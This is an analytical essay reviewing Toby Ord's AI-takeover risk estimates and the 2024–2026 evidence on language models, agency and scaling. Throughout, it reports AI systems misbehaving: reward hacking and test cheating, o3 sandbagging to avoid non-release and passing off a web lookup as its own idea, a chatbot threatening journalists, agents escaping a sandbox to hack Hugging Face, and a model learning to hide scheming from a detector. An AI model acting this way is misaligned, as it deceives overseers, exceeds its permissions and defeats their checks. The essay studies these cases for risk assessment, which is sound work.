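His last objection is that an AI that took over might later change its goals and give people back their freedom. Shah put the chance of this below 1%. An AI that had overpowered humanity would have little reason to let anyone change its goals, and a random change would be unlikely to favour humans. Keeping Fodor's first three figures but raising the last from 10% to 99% increases his total to about 1 in 200.

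Shah then tried the four steps with his own numbers:

0.8 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.99 ≈ 0.012

The 5% is low because he did not expect any single system to become powerful enough to dominate everyone. He thought it was more likely that a large share of the world's AI systems would have a motive to take power and would do so together. He gave this a probability of about 10%. Nearly all of his doubt was about the motive, since he thought such a group would succeed 95% of the time. The total then came to about 8%, close to Ord's 10%. Much of the gap between Fodor and Ord therefore depends on whether one imagines a single system acting alone or many systems in a world that already relies on AI.

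### Garfinkel's lower estimate

Ben Garfinkel, who like Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, knew the argument well. In a 2020 question-and-answer thread, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, he put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.1% and 1%, which is 10 to 100 times lower than Ord's estimate. Assuming a 50% chance of AGI, his range implies a risk of 0.2% to 2% if AGI is developed. He said this was the only one of Ord's estimates he meaningfully disagreed with. He still thought the risk was more than high enough to justify a lot of work, and the low end of his range equals Ord's estimate for nuclear war.

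Ben Garfinkel's reasons for doubting the classic argument, discussed in Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020), are mostly about how AI develops. The classic argument imagines a "brain in a box", a single system that rapidly surpasses human ability when little else like it exists. Garfinkel expected smoother progress, with increasingly general systems appearing one after another. People would then see small failures before large ones and have time to correct them.

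He also doubted that one could learn much by considering all the goals an intelligent system might have. Most possible goals may well be dangerous, but engineers do not pick goals at random. In machine learning, the same training process shapes what a system can do and what it tries to do, so developers can notice bad behaviour and correct it as the system becomes more capable. They also have a commercial reason to correct it, because customers will not buy a cleaning robot that keeps breaking vases, even if it cleans well.

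Gradual progress is a reason for optimism, but it helps most with failures that people can see. In the hospital example, the agent behaves well while deception is unlikely to work, so its developers would have nothing to correct. Someone in the thread suggested to Garfinkel that a fairly small jump might be enough for the first truly general system to gain control, even in a world full of powerful specialised ones. The risk that Shah puts at 8% does not depend on a jump, because it comes from many systems acting together.

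Garfinkel thought that opinion among people worried about AI had moved towards his over the previous few years, but he could not fully explain why. He accepted that the newer views, including his own, might be wrong. He also thought someone should have examined the classic arguments and restated them for machine learning soon after *Superintelligence* came out. Ngo, who was more worried, agreed that no public source yet made the case satisfactorily.

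Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, published in April 2021, did much to fill that gap. It breaks the case into six premises, including that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents, that safe agents will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and that some of the unsafe ones will seek power. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. In a note added in May 2022, he raised this to more than 10%, which is at least as high as Ord's estimate but for a period about half as long.

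## Language models, agency and knowledge of human values

By Ord's talk in February 2024, the leading AI systems were language models rather than systems that learned by playing games. He thought this had changed the danger in two ways. Language models were not agents by default, so the classical scenario did not directly apply, and they had learned a great deal about human values from their training text, whereas AlphaZero had learned nothing about them. Ord told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that these were "real gifts", and that language models had been developed first because they turned out to be the easiest kind of capable AI to build, not because anyone had steered towards them for safety.

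Luck of this kind can run out, and in the case of agency it largely has.

### Why predicting text does not make an agent

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model receives the start of a passage, such as "The nurse checked the patient's", and gives a probability to each possible next word. If the next word is "pulse", the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it would have given "pulse" a slightly higher probability. This process repeats for each word in a large part of everything people have written.

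The text a language model is trained to predict was written before the training began, so nothing the model does can change what comes next. AlphaZero, by contrast, earned its reward by steering a game towards a win. The language model's score depends only on how well it predicts the text, and it could not raise that score by gaining resources, deceiving people or avoiding being switched off.

Suppose the managers in the earlier hospital example ask a pure text predictor how to shorten their recorded waiting times. It will produce whatever text would plausibly follow the question. The answer will probably be sensible advice about beds and staff if the question reads like part of a management handbook, but it may be a plan to falsify the records if the question reads like part of a crime novel. The model gains nothing if the managers follow either plan, so it has no reason to hide anything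 from them.

A text predictor can still imitate someone who has goals. In early 2023, Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its search engine Bing before the model had finished its safety training. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an episode of the podcast *Within Reason*, Ord recalled that this chatbot could search the web, found that some journalists talking to it had written critical stories about it, and threatened them. In the talk, Ord had said that the system was not really seeking vengeance and was "simulating a persona who acts like that". This is a reasonable description, but it is reassuring only while the system can do nothing except talk, because a chatbot with an email account could send someone a threat that it wrote in character.

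Ord also expected that people would be able to turn language models into powerful agents. The simplest way is to write a program that prompts the model for the next action, carries it out, gives the model the result and repeats. He hoped that people would not have to do this. The first companies to reach AGI might build it as an aligned system that was not an agent, and use it to work out how to make agents safe. Or governments might outlaw advanced agents and let everyone benefit from systems that were not agents.

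Both hopes depended on restraint, since people would have to leave alone a kind of system that they could probably build.

### How reinforcement learning came back

OpenAI still used reinforcement learning to make ChatGPT. It showed people alternative replies to the same message, asked which they preferred, and trained the model to produce the kind they liked. Ord said on *Within Reason* that this gave the model a certain amount of agency, but that it was still only thinking one move ahead. It might avoid an insult because people would rate the reply badly, but it had no reason to plan beyond that reply.

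The larger change came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3, the first well-known "reasoning models", which write out a long chain of working before they answer. 80,000 Hours and Ord explained how such models are trained. The developer gives a pre-trained model a hard problem, usually in mathematics or programming, with an answer that a computer can check. The model writes many long attempts. A checker marks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. A variant called process supervision also marks the individual steps. Developers can train agents in a similar way, by giving the model tools and rewarding it for finishing a job.

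| Kind of training | What the training rewards | How far ahead it pays to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | A good guess at the next word | Not at all |
| Human ratings | A reply that people prefer | One reply |
| Problems with checkable answers | A correct final answer | A long chain of reasoning |
| Jobs done with tools | A result that passes a check | Many actions in a row |

The further down the table a model's training goes, the more it resembles AlphaZero's. The weakness of reward functions also returns, because a checker can only reward what it measures. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean behaviour that earns the reward without doing what the developers intended.

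Training can teach this. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at a programming problem, and the checker runs each program on three test cases. If the problem is moderately difficult, perhaps 100 attempts solve it and another 10 just print the three expected answers. The checker rewards all 110, so most of the reward goes to real solutions. But if the problem is beyond the model's ability, only the 10 that print the answers are rewarded. A weak checker therefore does the most damage on the hardest problems, which are the ones developers most need to improve the model.

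On *Within Reason*, Ord compared models that do this to a clever school student who cares only about marks and spends the exam guessing what the examiner wants to hear. He said the models had become "more like agents again", which he found "quite sad" because a system that might be optimising against people is not very safe. A few months earlier, he had told 80,000 Hours that his 2024 talk came at the "high water mark" of the changes it described, and that some had since reversed.

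He had found one example himself, in an OpenAI blog post promoting o3. The model was given a picture puzzle with the numbers 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and a question mark. The numbers are laid out like the positions of a gear stick, so the answer is R, for reverse. Partway through its working, o3 searched the web for the puzzle and found a newspaper page that explained the answer. It then wrote that the puzzle might be about cars, presenting this as a new idea. One example cannot show how common such behaviour is, but OpenAI missed this one in its own promotional post.

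Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested for cheating more systematically. Ward (2026) recounts in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that the group told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them. The model o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the position, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Because no honest strategy could win, these percentages are weak evidence of how often the models would cheat at a task they could do. But the runs show that the models could find an unintended route to a goal and would take it.

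Some tests have produced behaviour closer to what the 2020 argument described. On *Within Reason*, Ord discussed work by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, in which o3 learned that its developers would not release it if it did too well on a certain task. In some cases it deliberately did badly, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to hide its ability from the examiners. The logic is the same as that of the hospital agent that falsifies reports to avoid being switched off. The testers had designed the situation to see whether this would happen, so the result is much stronger evidence of what the model could do under pressure than of how it normally behaves.

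### What became of the non-agent hope

By late 2026, AI agents were in wide use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that work together as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering. Companies built agents without waiting for a safe non-agent AGI to tell them how, and governments did not ban advanced agents.

Some agents have already caused trouble outside the laboratory. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised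 actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases.

The US Senate held a hearing on such incidents in September, titled "Rogue AI". Chris Painter testified as president of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The Hugging Face incident resembles an early part of the route to power that Ord described in 2020, but these agents were trying to get test answers, which is far short of taking over the world. The incident is much better evidence that agents will pursue a goal by forbidden means than that they would keep gathering power afterwards.

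The particular hope Ord expressed in 2024 has mostly failed. Companies could still build a very capable system that only predicts text, but they have little reason to leave out reinforcement learning, which makes models more useful.

The agents that arrived are still different from the ones Ord feared in 2020. They reason mostly in English, which people can read. Ord called this "an absolute gift" on *Within Reason*, and again it was an accident that the most capable models worked this way. He admired OpenAI's decision not to train o3's reasoning to look better, because the reasoning would then stop being a faithful record. He described an OpenAI experiment that shows why. The company trained a model against a detector that looked for scheming, which means deliberately deceiving people in pursuit of a different goal. By the end, the detector found no scheming, because the model had learned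 to hide it rather than stop.

### The old problem of teaching a machine human values

Game-playing systems did not need human values to play. Ord told 80,000 Hours that when a program in a video game makes a shape representing a bullet hit one representing a person, it is not clear that the program is doing anything like killing as people understand it. It might just be making a move, like taking a knight in chess. If AGI had come from systems like these, its builders would have had to add every human concern separately.

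On *Within Reason*, Ord used a well-known thought experiment to show how much a simple goal leaves out. An AI system runs a paperclip factory with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The owners want only a reasonable number, and they do not want anyone to die for the sake of paperclips. They would also have opinions about smaller matters, such as whether the system may tell a polite lie or mislead a supplier by leaving something out.

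Stuart Russell, who wrote *Human Compatible*, thought machines could learn much about human values by reading. An enormous part of what people have written describes someone doing something and someone else being pleased or upset about it. In the talk, Ord said that Russell's prediction had come true with language models. He said they had been trained on something like a trillion words, including Wikipedia, novels, textbooks and probably more academic ethics than he had read. He described almost all fiction as people doing things to one another, with judgments of what they did.

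In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposed a machine whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences, but which starts out unsure what they are, and so studies people's behaviour and writings to learn them. Language models have this information about human preferences but lack the aim of satisfying them, since pre-training rewards them equally for predicting what a kind person or a cruel person would say.

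Ord concluded that the challenge had shifted from giving AI systems enough information about ethics to "making them care". In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin suggested that such a system "may know, but doesn't care", and Ord agreed.

One could object that the real problem was always getting an AI system to act on human values, rather than to understand them. Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* that a system with the goal of making people happy might put electrodes in their brains. It might understand that its programmers had not meant this, but its goal would still be to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant. On this view, any superhuman system would eventually understand human values, so learning them from text solves a problem that would have gone away anyway.

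I think the objection gives too little weight to timing. The system Bostrom describes would understand people only once it was extremely capable, and by then it would have reasons to resist correction. Language models acquired their knowledge of people while they were still weak enough for developers to retrain them. A developer can now use the word "honest" to train a model to be honest, and can ask a second model to judge whether it was. Ord's case in 2020 relied on people being unable to put human values into a reward function. That part of his argument is now much weaker, but it still has some force because a model can fool the one judging it.

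### Knowing, stating and acting

Whether a model cares about human values is hard to discuss without distinguishing between knowing a value, stating it and acting on it. In the hospital example, a model knows the relevant value if it can tell that delaying registration to improve the figures is dishonest. It states the value if it says, when asked, that it would not do this. It acts on the value if it runs the department for 100 days and registers patients promptly, even when this lowers its reward. Only acting on the value protects the patients, and a model could pass the first two tests by repeating what it has read.

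AISI has measured the gap between what models say and what they do. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In the cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text within set limits, and going outside them counts as cheating. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its 475 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% of the same number, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When a user challenged the models afterwards, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time, the security news site CyberScoop reports. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, and the researchers suspected the cause was how developers had trained them.

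A model might break a rule because it has misunderstood the task. Kouremetis (2026) tested this in *Every Model Cheats* by spelling the rule out. He gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The second set told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search for the answer. The strictest set listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

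The instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, so misunderstanding, or indifference to an unstated rule, explains much of the original cheating. It cannot explain the rest, because eight models still achieved some successes by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more after a warning than before. The method of cheating also changed, from searching the web to probing the computer systems that ran the test.

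### How easily training and company change behaviour

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that a little extra training can change how a model acts well outside the subject of that training. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or politics. They then asked the model open questions, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

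In the control experiment, a second copy of the model was trained on the same flawed code, but the user in these examples asked for it to teach a computer security class. That copy did not become misaligned. Since the code was identical, the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. The misaligned copy seems to have used its knowledge of people to infer what sort of character writes such code, and then to have played that character in other conversations. Its knowledge of human values made the bad behaviour broader, because a model needs a concept of malice to generalise from one malicious act to others.

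The result is limited because the model still answered most questions normally, and answering an open question is closer to stating a view than to acting on it. But a small share of bad examples can be enough to produce the effect. In an experiment in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), contaminating 1% to 5% of the training data made models dishonest in other domains.

Models can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without further training. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When he told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat.

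The cheating carried over to new problems. When agents were given a new task and an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The models had the same knowledge of right and wrong in each case, but they behaved very differently depending on what their neighbours were doing. People do this too, but it matters more for AI because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same weaknesses.

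### Evidence that models do act on human values

The best models now rarely cheat in at least some tests. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, the agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

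| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Differences in knowledge cannot explain gaps this large, because every model in the table was trained on enough text to recognise that deleting another team's file is inconsiderate. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models in the world, so a highly capable model need not cheat. Developers can evidently train much of this behaviour away, as Garfinkel's more optimistic view would predict.

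Other results support the same conclusion. Most of the cheating in Kouremetis's experiment stopped when he gave clear instructions, and the agents in Vaid's networks almost never cheated unless a neighboring agent set a bad example. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, the second copy of GPT-4o wrote insecure code for a good reason and stayed well behaved. A system secretly indifferent to human wishes could do all of this, but for today's models the simpler explanation is that training gave them reasonably decent habits.

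Good test results are weaker evidence when a model can tell that it is being tested. Ord noted on *Within Reason* that o3's reasoning often mentioned the possibility of a test. If a model behaves well only when it expects someone to check, tracking test results will not reveal this. A low average failure rate can also hide a few serious failures. Someone who cheats in 0.8% of exams is fairly honest, but when an AI system controls something important, the danger depends on which cases make up the 0.8%.

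### Why METR thought the risk was low

Anthropic tried to put all such evidence together for its own models in its *Risk Report* (2026). The report argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all their behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It concludes that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. One limitation it lists is that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

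Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed none.

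METR's reason matters more for Ord's estimate than its verdict. His 1 in 5 is conditional on AI surpassing humanity, and limited capabilities cannot make such a system safe. Safety would have to come from the safeguards and from the values the system learned in training, which are the parts of Anthropic's case that the reviewers found less convincing.

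## Whether learning from human text slows progress near human level

METR judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low mainly because of what the models could not yet do, so that judgment depends largely on how long such limits last. In his 2024 talk, Ord gave a reason they might last for some time. A system that learns from human writing may improve quickly until it is about as capable as the writers, then improve more slowly or stop improving.

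Ord was responding to Yudkowsky, who had expected AI to pass through the human range very quickly. Yudkowsky thought the difference between an ordinary person and a great scientist was small on the scale of possible ability, and that nothing about that range would slow a machine's progress. Ord accepted that language models were improving even faster than Yudkowsky had expected, but he thought the human range was special for them, because "that is the level of all the text they are trained on". Learning from human writing improves a model quickly while it is below that level, but may stop improving it once it gets there.

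### Three curves and what they mean for risk

Ord illustrated the disagreement with three curves of ability over time. On Yudkowsky's curve, ability rises ever more steeply through the human range. On the plateau curve, it climbs steeply to human level and then goes flat. On the third curve, developers find new kinds of training that take AI beyond human level, but progress returns to a slower speed, which puts a "kink" in the line.

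Suppose the range from an average adult to the best expert spans 10 points, AI has been gaining 20 points a year, and companies release a new model every six months. If progress doesn't slow, AI crosses the range in six months, and people may see only one model of roughly human ability before one that surpasses everybody. If progress slows to 2 points a year once AI enters the range, the crossing takes five years, and companies release ten models in that time.

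Each of those models would give people a chance to learn how a system about as clever as its makers behaves while they could still correct it or switch it off. A kink would therefore lower Ord's conditional risk, and a fast crossing would raise it. A plateau would give people even more time, but nobody would know how much, because a single new idea could end the plateau. AI could also still do harm during a plateau. Ord noted that a model no better than the best humans in any one area could still know more subjects than any human and write faster.

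He put all this cautiously. Models "may" plateau, he said, and they might not exceed the best humans "without some new approach".

### Doubts about the plateau

When Ord posted the transcript, a reader asked for his evidence. The reader agreed that human level was in some way special for models that learn from human text, but did not think the known evidence much supported the stronger claim that performance would level off there. The reader also pointed out that researchers could test this with quick experiments in particular fields. The criticism was fair, since Ord gave a reason in the talk to expect a plateau but no measurements.

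The reason is also weaker than it appears, because people often write down things they could not have worked out in their heads. A laboratory report may give the result of a two-year experiment, and a model that could reliably predict that result from the description of the method could do something the scientists could not when they started. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require far more than human ability, though training may not get close to that. Mistakes can also cancel out. If a hundred weak chess players blunder in different ways, the most common move in a position will often be better than a typical player's choice, and a model can learn to pick the most common move.

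To test Ord's claim, researchers would have to distinguish a ceiling at human level from other causes of a slowdown. They could train a model only on the games of weak chess players and see whether it ever beats the best of them. They could also compare progress across subjects. If human ability sets the ceiling, a model should stall at the level of the best human work in each subject, which it would reach at different times in law, chess and chemistry. If developers are running out of text or money, progress should slow in every subject at about the same time, however good the model is at each. The models tested would also have to learn only from text, since reinforcement learning gives a model another way to improve.

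### The scaling paradox

Ord's later work was mostly about running out of money and computing power. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he examined the "scaling laws" that had persuaded AI companies to build ever larger models. These laws concern a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's 2020 version implies that:

loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05)

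Halving the loss therefore takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. On OpenAI's graph, the loss fell from 6 to 3 as compute grew a millionfold, and halving it again would take another millionfold increase. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. According to this formula, an increase of that size lowers the loss by only 19%.

Ord gives two reasons why such poor returns still produced such impressive models. First, small falls in the loss went with large gains in what people could do with the models. Second, there was a lot of room to spend more. Academic computer scientists would have dismissed any experiment larger than all those before it in their field, but *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand* recounts how the pioneers of scaling saw that a company could afford it.

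Better algorithms also helped. Forethought cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training compute was growing fourfold a year, while new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these have the same effect as increasing compute twelvefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, compared with ten years from extra compute alone.

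The formula's curve does not bend at human level. Returns diminish from the smallest models onwards, for reasons unrelated to how clever the people who wrote the training text were. The scaling paradox is therefore a reason to expect progress to require ever more resources, but not to expect it to stop at any particular level.

In May 2025, Ord nevertheless told 80,000 Hours that there had been a kink just after GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 with ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and journalists reported that the company was disappointed. OpenAI launched the model quietly, said it was not a frontier model, and soon announced plans to retire it. Ord found this remarkable for the successor to GPT-4, though he said that performance was hard to measure and that not everyone agreed with him.

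The evidence for a kink was weaker than it sounds. A tenfold increase in compute is only about half the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on a logarithmic scale, and the 2020 formula implies that it reduces the loss by 11%, so one should have expected a modest improvement. If there was a kink, it came at too low a level of ability to fit the 2024 claim, because GPT-4 was still well below the best human experts in most fields. Wiblin suggested in the interview that companies might have been using up the good text, which would explain a slowdown at any level of ability.

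Overall progress did not slow down. Wiblin thought those who said pre-training was hitting a wall had probably been right, but pessimists about AI progress in general had on balance been wrong, because companies found other things to scale.

### From training to thinking time

The main alternative was inference, which means running the finished model. Ord compared pre-training to sending an employee through school and university, and inference to giving that employee more time to do the job. A model that submits its first attempt produces a worse report than one that can write a draft, criticise it and start again.

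A developer pays for pre-training once, however many people use the model, but someone has to pay for inference every time. In the 2025 interview, Ord supposes that AI would transform the world two model generations after GPT-4, and that each generation takes 100 times as much pre-training compute, for a total increase of 10,000 times. If developers got the same ability from inference instead, every use would cost 10,000 times as much, so work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000.

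Five months later, Ord gave a less favourable exchange rate in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, citing two estimates that matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training takes about 1,000 times as much inference. At that rate, matching two generations of such increases would multiply the inference compute needed for each use by a million. The essay's rough figures for reinforcement learning (RL) suggest that it scales worse than either pre-training or inference.

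| What the developer increases | When the cost arises | Increase needed for one GPT generation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Once per model | About 100 times |
| Inference | At every use | About 1,000 times |
| Reinforcement learning | Once per model | About 1,000,000 times |

OpenAI used heavy inference when it tested an early version of o3 on visual puzzles that Ord's ten-year-old child could solve in a couple of minutes. For each puzzle, the model made 1,024 separate attempts, each about 50 pages long, and gave the answer that came up most often. The attempts at a single puzzle contained about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and cost more than $1,000. o3 solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with about 20% for o1, but it used roughly a thousand times as much compute, so the results were consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1.

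Like a slowdown near human level, expensive inference would give people more warning. If the first superhuman system costs $10,000 an hour, nobody can run millions of copies of it, and researchers can study it before it becomes cheap. Ord suggested it might be worth spending $6 million on a six-hour demonstration for the United Nations General Assembly. Wiblin guessed that costs might fall by up to a factor of ten each year. At that rate, a system that cost $10,000 an hour today would cost $10 an hour in three years. Ord replied that the price would stop falling at some point, and that nobody knew where.

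This warning only works if people outside the company hear about it. Ord pointed out that a developer could run a model with enormous amounts of inference for its own purposes and pass human level without telling anyone.

### How training can go beyond its examples

Reinforcement learning offers a way past any limit that human text might set, because the model no longer has to copy human answers. Training only requires some way to judge which of the model's own answers are good.

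The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. Its neural network quickly estimated who was winning and which moves were promising. The program then used those estimates to search through many possible continuations, which took perhaps thousands of times as much computing but found better moves. DeepMind trained the network to choose those better moves without searching. The improved network made the next searches more effective, and they produced still better moves to learn from. Ord thinks the program repeated this cycle more than 1,000 times, passing the best human players on the way, before it stopped improving.

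Ord saw no reason in principle why a reasoning model could not do something similar by thinking for a long time and then learning to give the resulting answer immediately. In 2025, he put the chance that this exact method would work at perhaps 10%, but he thought there was a substantial chance that a related method would. Such a method could lead to "explosive" gains, and the finished model could still be cheap to run because all the extra inference would happen during training.

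By October 2025, Ord was more pessimistic about how far reinforcement learning could go. He wrote that it had a record of letting systems "burst through the human level", but that it scaled badly for language models. On a difficult mathematics exam for high-school students, 100 times as much inference typically raised a model's score from 20% to 80%, while the same gain took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The early gains had seemed to require almost no extra compute because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. OpenAI's first reasoning models used about 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, so a tenfold increase hardly changed the total. Once the two were equal, a further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply total training compute by 5.5.

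He concluded that the industry might have lost its means of turning more compute into more intelligence, and would have to rely on giving models more time. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he softened this into a forecast that scaling would become perhaps half as important to AI progress as it had been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027 onwards rather than in 2026. Fast progress in 2026 is therefore consistent with that forecast, but it bears on his 2024 claim about progress near human level.

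### Mathematics passed the human level

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow could "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. The proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers. The method taught in schools takes about n^3 steps for two grids with n rows each. Over decades, researchers had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the best possible exponent to be 2. The AI proved that it is exactly 9/4, so no method can take fewer than about n^2.25 steps.

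No human had proved either result, so at proving theorems AI has passed the human level.

The plateau curve was therefore wrong for mathematics, and the kink is hard to see there too. In September 2024, OpenAI was advertising o1 with its results on a high-school exam. Two years later, its models were settling questions that the best mathematicians in the world had failed to answer. Crossing most of the human range that quickly looks much more like Yudkowsky's curve than either of Ord's.

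However, Ord's claim applied only if there was no new approach. Developers did adopt one, using the kind of reinforcement learning that had produced o1 and o3 and giving the models much more time to think. A model that learned only from text might still have levelled off, but this no longer matters much for risk, because every leading company went beyond training on text.

Ord gave his view of AI mathematics in July 2026, before either result. By then, AI had disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. According to Wiblin, Ord thought this was impressive because the disproof connected two areas that nobody had known were related. But he said that mathematicians also have to pick out the interesting questions from an infinite number of true statements, and sometimes invent new theories, as Claude Shannon did with information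 theory. He had not seen AI do either. The two later proofs do not resolve this objection, since human mathematicians had posed both questions long before.

### Work that a computer cannot check

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a program can check thousands of attempts almost at once. In July, Ord contrasted this with running a café. An AI learning to make a profit in the same way might first have to run 100,000 cafés that lost money.

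Ord warned 80,000 Hours in 2025 that reinforcement learning had a poor record of producing skills that carry over from one task to another. DeepMind's Atari work produced about 50 separate agents, one for each game, and being good at one game generally did not help with another. Language models were such an advance because what they learned from text did carry over. Among people, mathematical talent goes with ability in other subjects, but an AI that learned mathematics through reinforcement learning might not get better at running a business. If most new progress comes from reinforcement learning, AI could become superhuman in a few narrow areas and improve much more slowly elsewhere.

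METR tested this in November 2026 by adding tasks that need judgment to its usual software tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the added tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

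A gap remains between clean and messy work, at least on these tasks. The results do not establish a plateau, because one set of results cannot show whether ability has stopped rising or is further behind but still rising. Finding out would require repeating the tests on several generations of models. It is also unclear how far the gap extends. Wiblin called the difference between clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI, and said the best attempts to measure it include a real café and a shop with AI managers.

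If the gap lasts, its effect on risk is mixed. Hacking, the first stage of the route to power that Ord described in 2020, is easy to check because an agent either gets into a computer or does not. Safety research depends much more on judgment. The task on which METR's researchers found nothing useful was safety work, since people design tests to find out what a model might do. AI could become superhuman at some dangerous skills while it is still little help in controlling them. None of Ord's three curves shows this possibility, because each has only one line for ability.

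But taking over the world would also require a good deal of judgment. Ord compared a new superintelligence to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best candidate for any entry-level job and still be unable to run Apple, because it would lack experience of the company and nobody would have had time to learn to trust it. He guessed that catching up might take six months to 20 years, depending on the job. This is a better argument about the economy than about safety, though, because an AI system trying to seize power would not have to be good at every job.

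### How long a task agents can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon would complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the model itself took.

At the start of 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR researcher's January prediction that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November, GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons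 were doubling every 3.6 months.

Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold in a year. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year, so they grew less than fourfold each year, and progress on this measure has since sped up.

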